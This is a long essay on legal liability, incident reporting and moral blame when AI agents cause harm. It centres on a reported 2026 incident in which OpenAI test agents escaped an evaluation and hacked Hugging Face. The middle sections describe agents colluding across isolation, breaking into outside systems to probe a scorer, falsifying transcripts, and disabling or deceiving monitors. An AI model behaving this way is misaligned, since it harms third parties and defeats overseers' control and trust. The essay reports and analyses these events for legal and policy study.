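Companies have been slow to report what their AI agents do. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

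No U.S. federal law clearly requires such reports. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 and set the usual deadline at 72 hours. But all three define an incident narrowly, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no case of an agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the definition.

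The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, which found the report inadequate and opened an investigation. Even under the Act, OpenAI may not have had to report the intrusion, because it injured nobody and did no serious damage to property.

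The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in September, demanded in October that AI companies disclose incidents and fix the harm. Its leaders warned against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force called compliance a national security obligation but named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A company that ignored the demand would probably be more likely to damage its relations with the government than to be fined.

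GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that the law also cover near misses and incidents during testing and internal use. Reporting these would help because a fault that does no harm in one setting can do severe harm in another. For example, an agent that mistakenly submits a form to the State Department could as easily have submitted one to a bank.

Candid reports make the company that writes them easier to sue. As Hoefer points out, a report that sets out which safeguards failed, and when the engineers knew, is just what a plaintiff's lawyer wants. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early disclosure. American aviation law offers a useful precedent. Accident victims generally can't use the federal safety board's conclusions as evidence in a damages claim, but they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for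 AI agents could encourage honest reports while still allowing injured people to claim damages.

American law has traditionally been reluctant to make companies repair products they have already sold, unless a statute or a regulator orders a recall. Recalling a million kettles is expensive, but a developer that runs its agent in the cloud can often fix every customer's agent in an afternoon, so it has much less excuse for leaving a known fault in place. The federal practices of October say that developers should strengthen their controls before restarting a system. GovAI would require a repair plan and have someone check that the developer carried it out.

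### When software is a defective product

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to free up space on her laptop, and it permanently deletes ten years of family photographs. If she sues the developer in the United States, she may first have to show that the agent is a product. Courts built product liability law around physical goods and often treated software as a service. That is starting to change. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the developer of a chatbot over the death of a teenager who had used it. The parties later agreed to settle.

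In many states, a person who claims a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. The woman can propose an obvious one, in which the agent moves the photographs to a folder that it empties after 30 days. Her case would be much harder if she argued that the model should have understood how much the photographs mattered, because she would have to show that the developer could have trained it to do so reliably. Design claims over AI agents are therefore likely to focus on the ordinary software around the model, where an expert can point to a missing check.

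A claim for failure to warn depends on whether a better warning would have changed what she did. She can say that she would have backed up her photographs. A user who dismisses every notice unread will find this harder to prove.

Product liability also covers manufacturing defects, such as a badly fixed handle on a single kettle, and the maker's care is no defence. If an AI agent deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 tasks, courts will probably treat the deletion as a question of design because every copy of the software is the same, even though the failure looks a little like one bad kettle in 10,000.

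The developer may argue that the user altered or misused the product, but this usually fails if the developer should have expected what she did. If she switched off approvals in the settings, she used an option the developer provided. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests off, so it could hardly call that unforeseeable. The developer would have a much better defence if she had rewritten the agent's code to remove a check on deletions.

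Companies that build products on another company's AI model often change how it behaves. A template bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, would treat the model's developer as the manufacturer unless a third party altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Adding standing instructions would rarely be enough to change that, because developers design their models to take them.

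Updates also complicate the defence. American courts traditionally judge a product as it was when the maker sold it, but the UIC Law Library points out that an AI system can change after release. If the developer updated the agent on the morning it deleted the photographs, there is little reason to judge the version sold a year earlier.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software will count as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. The directive originally applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. EU countries must write the rules into national law, so some details will vary.

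A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The agent is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider that it may keep learning after release. The woman could claim for her photographs because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

The directive also makes her case easier to prove. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, while protecting its trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage,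 is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers normally escape liability for defects that probably arose after they put a product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under their control. A developer that runs its agent in the cloud and doesn't fix a known fault therefore takes a considerable risk of liability. In most countries, developers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument should rarely work when an agent deletes the wrong files, since developers have known for some time that agents do this.

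The directive helps people more than businesses. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes that it concerns damage to natural persons. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that it covers property used both privately and for work, such as a laptop. But it excludes purely financial losses and property used only for work, so neither the traveller with the $3,000 hotel suite nor car rental firms like those that lost their bookings at PocketOS could claim under it.

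It is also unclear which AI agents the new rules cover at first. OpenAI opened Dots to European users on 2 December 2026, and if that counts as putting it on the market, Dots arrived a week too early to be covered. But the directive's preamble treats software as newly marketed when an update changes it substantially, so a large enough update could bring an older agent under the rules.

The proposed AI Liability Directive, which dealt with liability for fault, would have helped some of the people left out. It covered claims by companies as well as individuals, and would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by an AI agent therefore has to rely on each country's ordinary law of negligence or contract.

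### What remains after reasonable care

In American law, a claim that a product was defectively designed is close to a negligence claim, so a developer that could not reasonably have made its agent safer will usually win. Under true strict liability, the developer would still have to pay for the harm its agent caused.

Suppose an AI agent that organises files has a million users. Each year it destroys data belonging to 100 outsiders who share folders with those users, costing each outsider $20,000. A confirmation step would cost the developer $500,000 a year and prevent 90 of the 100 accidents. A second safeguard would cost another $400,000 and prevent five more.

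| | No precautions | Confirmation step | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | $0 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Expected harm | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $2,000,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a developer who omits the confirmation step is careless, because the step costs $500,000 and prevents $1.8 million of harm. The second safeguard costs four times as much as the harm it prevents, so a careful developer can leave it out. Ten people will still lose a total of $200,000. They bear that loss themselves under a negligence rule, while the developer pays for it under strict liability.

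Strict liability would not make the developer buy the second safeguard, since paying another $100,000 in damages is cheaper. If courts judge care accurately, strict liability and negligence lead to the same precautions. But strict liability raises the cost of offering the agent at all, as the economist and lawyer Steven Shavell showed for accidents generally in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If the agent earns the developer $150,000 a year before damages, the developer keeps that profit under a negligence rule while outsiders lose $200,000. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $50,000 a year, so it would have to charge each of its million users about 5 cents more a year or withdraw the agent. That is a small increase, and if users won't pay it, the agent is probably not worth the damage it causes.

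Courts also can't judge care accurately if they can't see what happened. Suppose only one victim in five can prove that the developer left out the confirmation step. The developer would then expect to pay $400,000 for leaving it out, less than the $500,000 it would cost to add. Strict liability solves this problem because victims no longer have to prove carelessness. But if only one in five can prove that the agent destroyed their data, the developer again expects to pay $400,000 and still saves money by leaving out the step, so victims need logs under either rule.

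Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes perhaps the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil argues that negligence cases tend to focus on particular missing precautions rather than on the decision to train and release a system that its developer does not fully understand. He would treat that decision like blasting with dynamite, where the company pays for the damage however careful it was. No company can pay for a large enough catastrophe, so Weil would allow punitive damages (extra damages meant to deter) in cases where the harm was smaller but could easily have been catastrophic. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

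The comparison with dynamite fits everyday AI agents less well. Somebody should pay for almost everything an explosion does to a neighbour's house, but an AI agent can properly cost people money, for instance by moving the bar's whiskey order to a cheaper distributor. A strict rule would therefore have to be limited to certain losses, such as destroyed data, false accusations and unauthorised payments. Users also need some reason to be careful, so a court should reduce the compensation of a user who ignored a clear warning. With those limits, strict liability seems fair for harm to outsiders, who neither chose the agent nor profited from it.

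### Lawsuits, bills and a shield

The White House says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this, along with doubts about whether existing law is adequate. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law".

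A good argument for lawsuits is that a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of, whereas a regulator has to predict which precautions matter. But lawsuits can replace rules only if injured people can win them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support claims over AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

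In March 2026, however, the administration itself recommended that states should not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully, as Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Some protection is sensible, since a developer can't prevent every fraud, but a blanket rule would also protect a developer that could easily have blocked a common type of fraud.

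The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, individuals and attorneys general could sue developers, and contract terms that waive these rights or unreasonably limit liability would have no effect. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. States could keep stronger laws.

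The bill's standard is mostly familiar. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect, and notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a design claim can rest on a reasonable alternative design. The ten outsiders in the example would probably still lose, because the only available improvement cost more than it saved. The bill would mainly help by settling that AI is a product and by stopping developers from using their terms to avoid claims.

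Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as a draft in October 2026, would go further and make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. The roofer would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue when AI agents cause harm. Democrats presented it on the same day as a Senate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

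The Future of Life Institute (2026) would limit strict liability to catastrophes. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design and training. That argument also applies to people with small claims, such as the roofer, who can't get that evidence either. A better reason for the limit is that catastrophic harm can exceed any loss the developer has accounted for in its prices, while thousands of small claims would burden the courts.

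Other drafts would impose a general duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Overriding state law would leave injured people worse off if it also removed claims they can already bring. Hawley's separate bill with Senator Chris Murphy concerns models' hacking skills.

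Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. It would shield developers from many civil claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI for clients, provided the developers publish certain information about how their models work and where they fail. Developers would still be liable for recklessness. The argument is that a doctor knows the patient, has a licence and insurance, and can judge whether to rely on the software. A developer that fears a lawsuit over every diagnosis might not offer the tool.

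This makes some sense for software that gives a doctor advice. It makes less sense for an AI agent that acts before the doctor can check what it's doing. There are also precautions that only the developer can take. In the file-organising example, a developer with a complete shield would save $500,000 by leaving out a step that prevents $1.8 million of harm. Disclosure would help professionals choose a safer agent, but the outsiders who lose their data have no say in that choice.

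### Software that nobody can recall

Most of these duties depend on the developer keeping some control over its product after release. OpenClaw is open-source software that people download and connect to a language model of their choice. Shapira and colleagues note that, on a personal computer, it can by default access all the user's files, passwords and services. If its makers find a dangerous fault, they can publish a warning and a new version, but they can't install the new version on every computer or switch off the old one.

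How much anyone can monitor an agent depends on the model it uses. If the user connects OpenClaw to Claude, Anthropic can at least see the requests that reach its servers and refuse some of them. Kimi K2.5, which four of the agents in that study used, has downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Someone can run it on her own hardware without permission, and no company sees what the agent does. She can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

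Developers who give up control of a model by publishing its weights should do more before release. They can test how the model behaves after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, and restrict the agent's access to files by default. Once the weights are public, the developer has almost no precaution left besides careful testing, so the case for strict liability is in some ways stronger than it is for a cloud service.

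But open release also has benefits that a court would not count in a lawsuit. Outside researchers can inspect the software, and users don't have to send private files to a company. Volunteers who earn nothing from a program cannot raise its price to cover damages, and strict liability might make them stop. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells is liable for the defects. This distinction seems sensible, although it leaves someone harmed by an agent that a neighbour installed at home with a claim only against the neighbour.

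The AI LEAD Act would allow a deployer to be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or out of the court's reach. The bill defines "deployer" to include people who use AI for personal purposes, so someone who installs OpenClaw at home could have to pay for the developer's design mistake. Congress could avoid this by limiting the rule to businesses.

### Who can pay

A right to compensation is worth little if the developer has no money and no insurance. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, has offered them exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If the bar owner's insurer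 has added such an exclusion to her policy, she may have to pay for the distributor's records herself.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, so the premiums from a thousand buildings can pay for the few that burn. But AI agents from one developer share the same faults. If a bad update made an agent delete the wrong folder for 50,000 customers overnight, at $2,000 each, the claims would total $100 million. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses.

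Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI mistakes. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such policies could also improve safety, because an insurer can refuse to cover an agent unless it has logs, spending caps and a way to stop it. Compulsory insurance, which Weil proposes, would extend these safeguards to more agents, but only if insurers are willing to sell enough cover.

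Large developers can pay substantial claims from their own funds, but the Future of Life Institute says they use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the model. The institute's product liability bill would void such terms, and LawAI suggests that Congress consider limiting them. Without a limit, the roofer may have to sue the company least able to prevent the next invented review.

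Even the richest developers can't be sure what they will owe. According to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic warned in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question. The company filed in October to sell its shares to the public, and people who buy them take on part of the liability risk. So do the people its agents might harm, because an insurer that cannot estimate the claims will charge a great deal for cover or refuse to sell it.

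## Who is liable when an AI agent does what would be a crime for a person?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A person who did this would probably face prosecution. OpenAI says no human directed the agents, and it is doubtful whether anyone committed a crime under American law.

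### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and use security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, and was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have no known solution. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

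OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and some of those that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them, though it could remove confidential information from their report.

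They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The attack didn't improve their scores. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the right answer, and the scorer did not check how they had got it.

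The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Over the following week, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and that agents were reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing soon resumed. OpenAI says its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July, and that it then traced the attack and told Hugging Face. In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.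 If that is right, OpenAI's monitoring entirely missed hundreds of agents attacking another company for more than two days.

Anthropic and Google have also disclosed intrusions by their models, and SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta has too. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

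### A guilty act without a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty act and a guilty state of mind in the same person. A diner who leaves with someone else's coat is a thief if he knows it isn't his, but not if he thinks it is.

In the Hugging Face attack, software carried out the act and also produced the nearest thing to a guilty mind. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway. Such a note would be damning if an employee had written it, but a court can't try software. OpenAI's staff didn't carry out the attack and, as far as anyone has shown, didn't want it.

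At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking the reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout. The result, he said, would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The substitution has this effect because it introduces a person with a guilty mind, which the real case lacks.

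The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, requires intentional access without authorisation. OpenAI may well have accessed Hugging Face's computers in the legal sense, because the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's AI agent as the tool of whoever was using it, and OpenAI was using these agents itself. Intent would be harder to establish, because Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

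In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet. It copied itself much faster than he had expected and crashed machines around the country. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because he had intended the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. The government did not have to prove that he intended the damage. So losing control of a program is no defence for someone who sent it to break in. OpenAI, however, had set its agents to break into software inside a closed test and did not intend them to enter anyone else's computers.

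Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks this excuse no longer works. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could claim not to know that its agents might do such a thing, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least "knowing". This is a good argument about carelessness but a weaker one about intention. A construction company that builds hundreds of towers can be almost certain that a worker will die, yet nobody would say that it killed him intentionally. Similarly, OpenAI can expect that some agent will break out of some test without knowing which agent, when, or whose computers it will enter.

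Even if the law changed, prosecutors would have trouble with the evidence. Agents at OpenAI were trying to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. Prosecutors therefore could not fully rely even on the transcripts in this case.

### Other routes to a conviction

Someone who commits a crime through an innocent person is as guilty as if he had done it himself. In *R v Michael* (1840), an English mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and her own five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder although she had not planned for the boy to give the poison. American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" another to do something criminal.

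This rule, or simply the idea that the software is a tool, would make a thief liable if he told an AI agent to empty a company's accounts, even if the agent did it in a way he never thought of. Neither helps when no human wanted a crime, whereas the mother wanted the baby to die, even though her plan went wrong in its details.

Recklessness requires less. A person is reckless if he knows of a serious and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, like a driver who races through a crowded street. Many American states treat a reckless killing as manslaughter. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, prosecutors might have a case against a manager who knew that agents were escaping but kept the tests running.

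Recklessness alone is not enough for hacking, because the federal act's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer. Recklessness also requires someone to have been aware of the risk. At OpenAI, one team had seen the warning signs in May, but other people made the decisions in July.

When deciding whether a company is guilty of a crime, courts can sometimes combine what different employees knew. American companies are generally guilty of crimes that their employees commit on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Normally, this requires a guilty employee. But in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let the jury add up what the bank's employees knew. The bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the court accepted that flagrant indifference to its reporting duty could count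 as wilfulness.

A prosecutor could try to combine the May observations with the July decision in the same way, to show that OpenAI as a company knew its agents were getting out. But the bank's crime was failing to file reports that a statute required. No federal statute makes it a crime to let an AI agent escape, so there would be no offence for OpenAI's combined knowledge to help prove.

Congress could create a crime that does not require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 because food was stored in a rat-infested company warehouse. He had not intended this, but he had the power to correct it and had not done so. The doctrine behind his conviction mostly covers food, medicines and similar dangers to the public, and courts would hesitate to extend it to hacking, where a conviction can mean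 years in prison.

### Is anyone liable at all?

Ohm partly shares Weil's concern that nobody may be liable when an AI agent does what would be a crime for a human. He said AI agents are exposing gaps in the laws that protect people and infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. But he also praised the common law of torts as flexible enough to deal with new situations, Roll Call reports.

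These positions are compatible. An injured business that sues for negligence does not need to prove that anyone had a guilty mind. OpenAI's own account describes warning signs in May and a return to testing in July, which would give Hugging Face a lot of evidence for such a claim. Weil's warning applies best to a developer that took every reasonable precaution but whose agent still broke into a hospital. Nobody would have had a guilty mind or been careless, so without strict liability the hospital would bear the loss.

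Ohm proposed amending the hacking act so people could sue developers and deployers for damage from an AI agent's cyberattack. Victims can already sue under the act, but they must prove intentional access, as Amazon had to in its case against Perplexity. The amendment would therefore help only if it dropped or relaxed that requirement for AI agents. Ohm would impose strict liability for serious injuries and deaths.

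### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the claim rests on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. Because the state law covers causing access, it suits the case better than the federal act does. LASST need not show that OpenAI's staff entered Hugging Face's systems themselves.

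LASST also relies on California's Assembly Bill 316, which addresses the excuse that the AI acted on its own, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running without proper safeguards. A judge may find that knowing about unsafe agents is different from knowing about an attack on Hugging Face. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge the people behind AI by objective standards would remove this obstacle, but no court has adopted it.

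Another problem for LASST is that the agents did not break into its computers. Under California's computer crime law, normally only the owner of the damaged computer can sue for compensation, and Assembly Bill 316 refers to harm to the plaintiff. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order to prevent further attacks, not just an opinion on past ones. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

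### The states step in

State attorneys general don't have to own a damaged computer to sue. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, sent OpenAI a letter with a list of questions and asked it to stop the kind of test that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run such tests responsibly. Their main complaint was that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was in fact isolated.

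California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed the company in September and, according to the state, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Neither of the lawsuit's two claims requires the state to prove that OpenAI intended any hacking.

One is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole public has a right to, such as clean water or safe roads. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) explains Bonta's argument that OpenAI put the public and critical infrastructure at risk by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. There is some precedent for using nuisance law in this way. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous.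 But lead paint had poisoned children across the state, while OpenAI's agents have mainly harmed particular organisations. The state will have to persuade the court that the risk of much worse harm is enough.

The other claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, which would break California's Unfair Competition Law. This claim looks safer because it concerns what OpenAI's staff said rather than what its agents did. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised safety while its models were, in Bonta's words, failing to follow instructions and deceiving monitors. OpenAI can reply that it published much of the evidence itself, including an October report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring.

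Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 or so incidents is one violation, OpenAI would owe about $200,000, a negligible amount for the company. If the court instead counted each Californian misled by a safety promise, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for a million people.

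An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair complaint about enforcement, but the fact that other companies have the same problem is a weak defence. The nonprofit's case is a little over two months old and the state's less than three weeks, so a trial in either is probably a long way off.

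### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the criminal law. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, the day after Hawley chaired the hearing at which Ohm spoke. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

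The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover operators and developers of AI agents, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators, who put an agent to work, would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Both would face criminal charges and claims for damages, and state attorneys general could prosecute alongside the federal government.

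The standard for operators is fairly lenient. If the bar owner's agent broke into the distributor's accounts while ordering whiskey, she would have committed a crime only if she had known what it was likely to do. Roll Call describes the rule slightly differently, as liability for "reckless deployment", which would also cover an owner who saw a serious risk and ignored it.

Developers face a much stricter rule. Almost every company that sells a good coding agent knows the agent could hack something, because finding a bug and exploiting one take much the same skills. Liability would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that any one person at OpenAI knew about both the May warnings and the July decision. They could argue that a reasonable company would have passed the warnings on.

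Murphy says executives whose products do damage could go to prison. The hacking act's maximum sentences for most first offences range from one year for simple unauthorised access to ten years for intentional damage. If the bill used the same scale, a careless developer should be near the bottom. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu reported the following week, would be limited to civil claims.

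The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, and most of the other Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. Like Senator Warner's bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Would it punish the wrong people?

Security researchers break into computers for a living, and many now use AI agents to do it. Those who have the owner's permission face little legal risk because their access is authorised, but those who look for flaws without asking face more. The Justice Department has a policy, which Bailey helped to develop, of not prosecuting researchers who act in good faith under the hacking act. But the policy is not a defence in court, and it does not bind state attorneys general, who would gain the power to prosecute under this bill. Congress could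 solve most of this problem by writing the policy into the act.

Developers' own tests are harder to protect. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test meant to reveal dangerous skills, and such a test is uninformative if the developer leaves every safeguard on. A developer that feared prosecution might run fewer of these tests. The bill partly addresses this by covering developers that should have known what their agents could do, so staying ignorant would not protect a company. A court could also expect different precautions in a test, such as a network that is actually closed and someone watching it, instead of a model that refuses to hack.

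Careful firms are at risk because jurors would judge whether each precaution was "reasonable" after it had failed, when the failure looks obvious, and there is not yet an agreed standard for containing AI agents. A mistake about this costs the developer money in a civil case, but in a criminal case it could send an engineer to prison. The prosecution would at least have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Congress could also protect developers that followed October's federal practices on logging and incidents, once those practices are detailed enough to test compliance.

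Bailey has a more basic doubt. Computer crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, and he told Johnson it was unclear whether rewriting the act for AI agents would help. The developer rule does depart from the rest of the act, which punishes people for what they meant to do. A narrower crime would fit the act better. It would cover developers who keep running AI agents after learning that the agents have broken into other people's systems, without taking serious steps to stop them. Ordinary carelessness would remain a matter for damages. The narrower rule would not cover a company in which one part did not know what another was doing, unless Congress also required developers to report every escape to a named executive with the power to stop the tests.

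## Is anyone morally to blame when nobody intended the harm?

Prosecutors may find no guilty mind behind the attack on Hugging Face, but we can still ask whether anyone at OpenAI did wrong. Someone is morally to blame for a wrong if it is fair to resent them, criticise them or expect an apology for it. People can deserve blame for carelessness as well as malice. But some philosophers think AI systems will cause harm for which nobody deserves blame, because the people involved were too far removed from what the software did. They call this a responsibility gap.

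### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people usually divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer tells the operator what a machine will do. If someone gets hurt, the operator is responsible if the machine did what the manufacturer said, and the manufacturer is responsible if it did something else. For example, a man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the company that made it.

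Machines that learn while in use fit neither half of this rule. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. Neither the parents nor the manufacturer told it to gallop. The manufacturer designed it to try out new ways of walking and may not have predicted this one.

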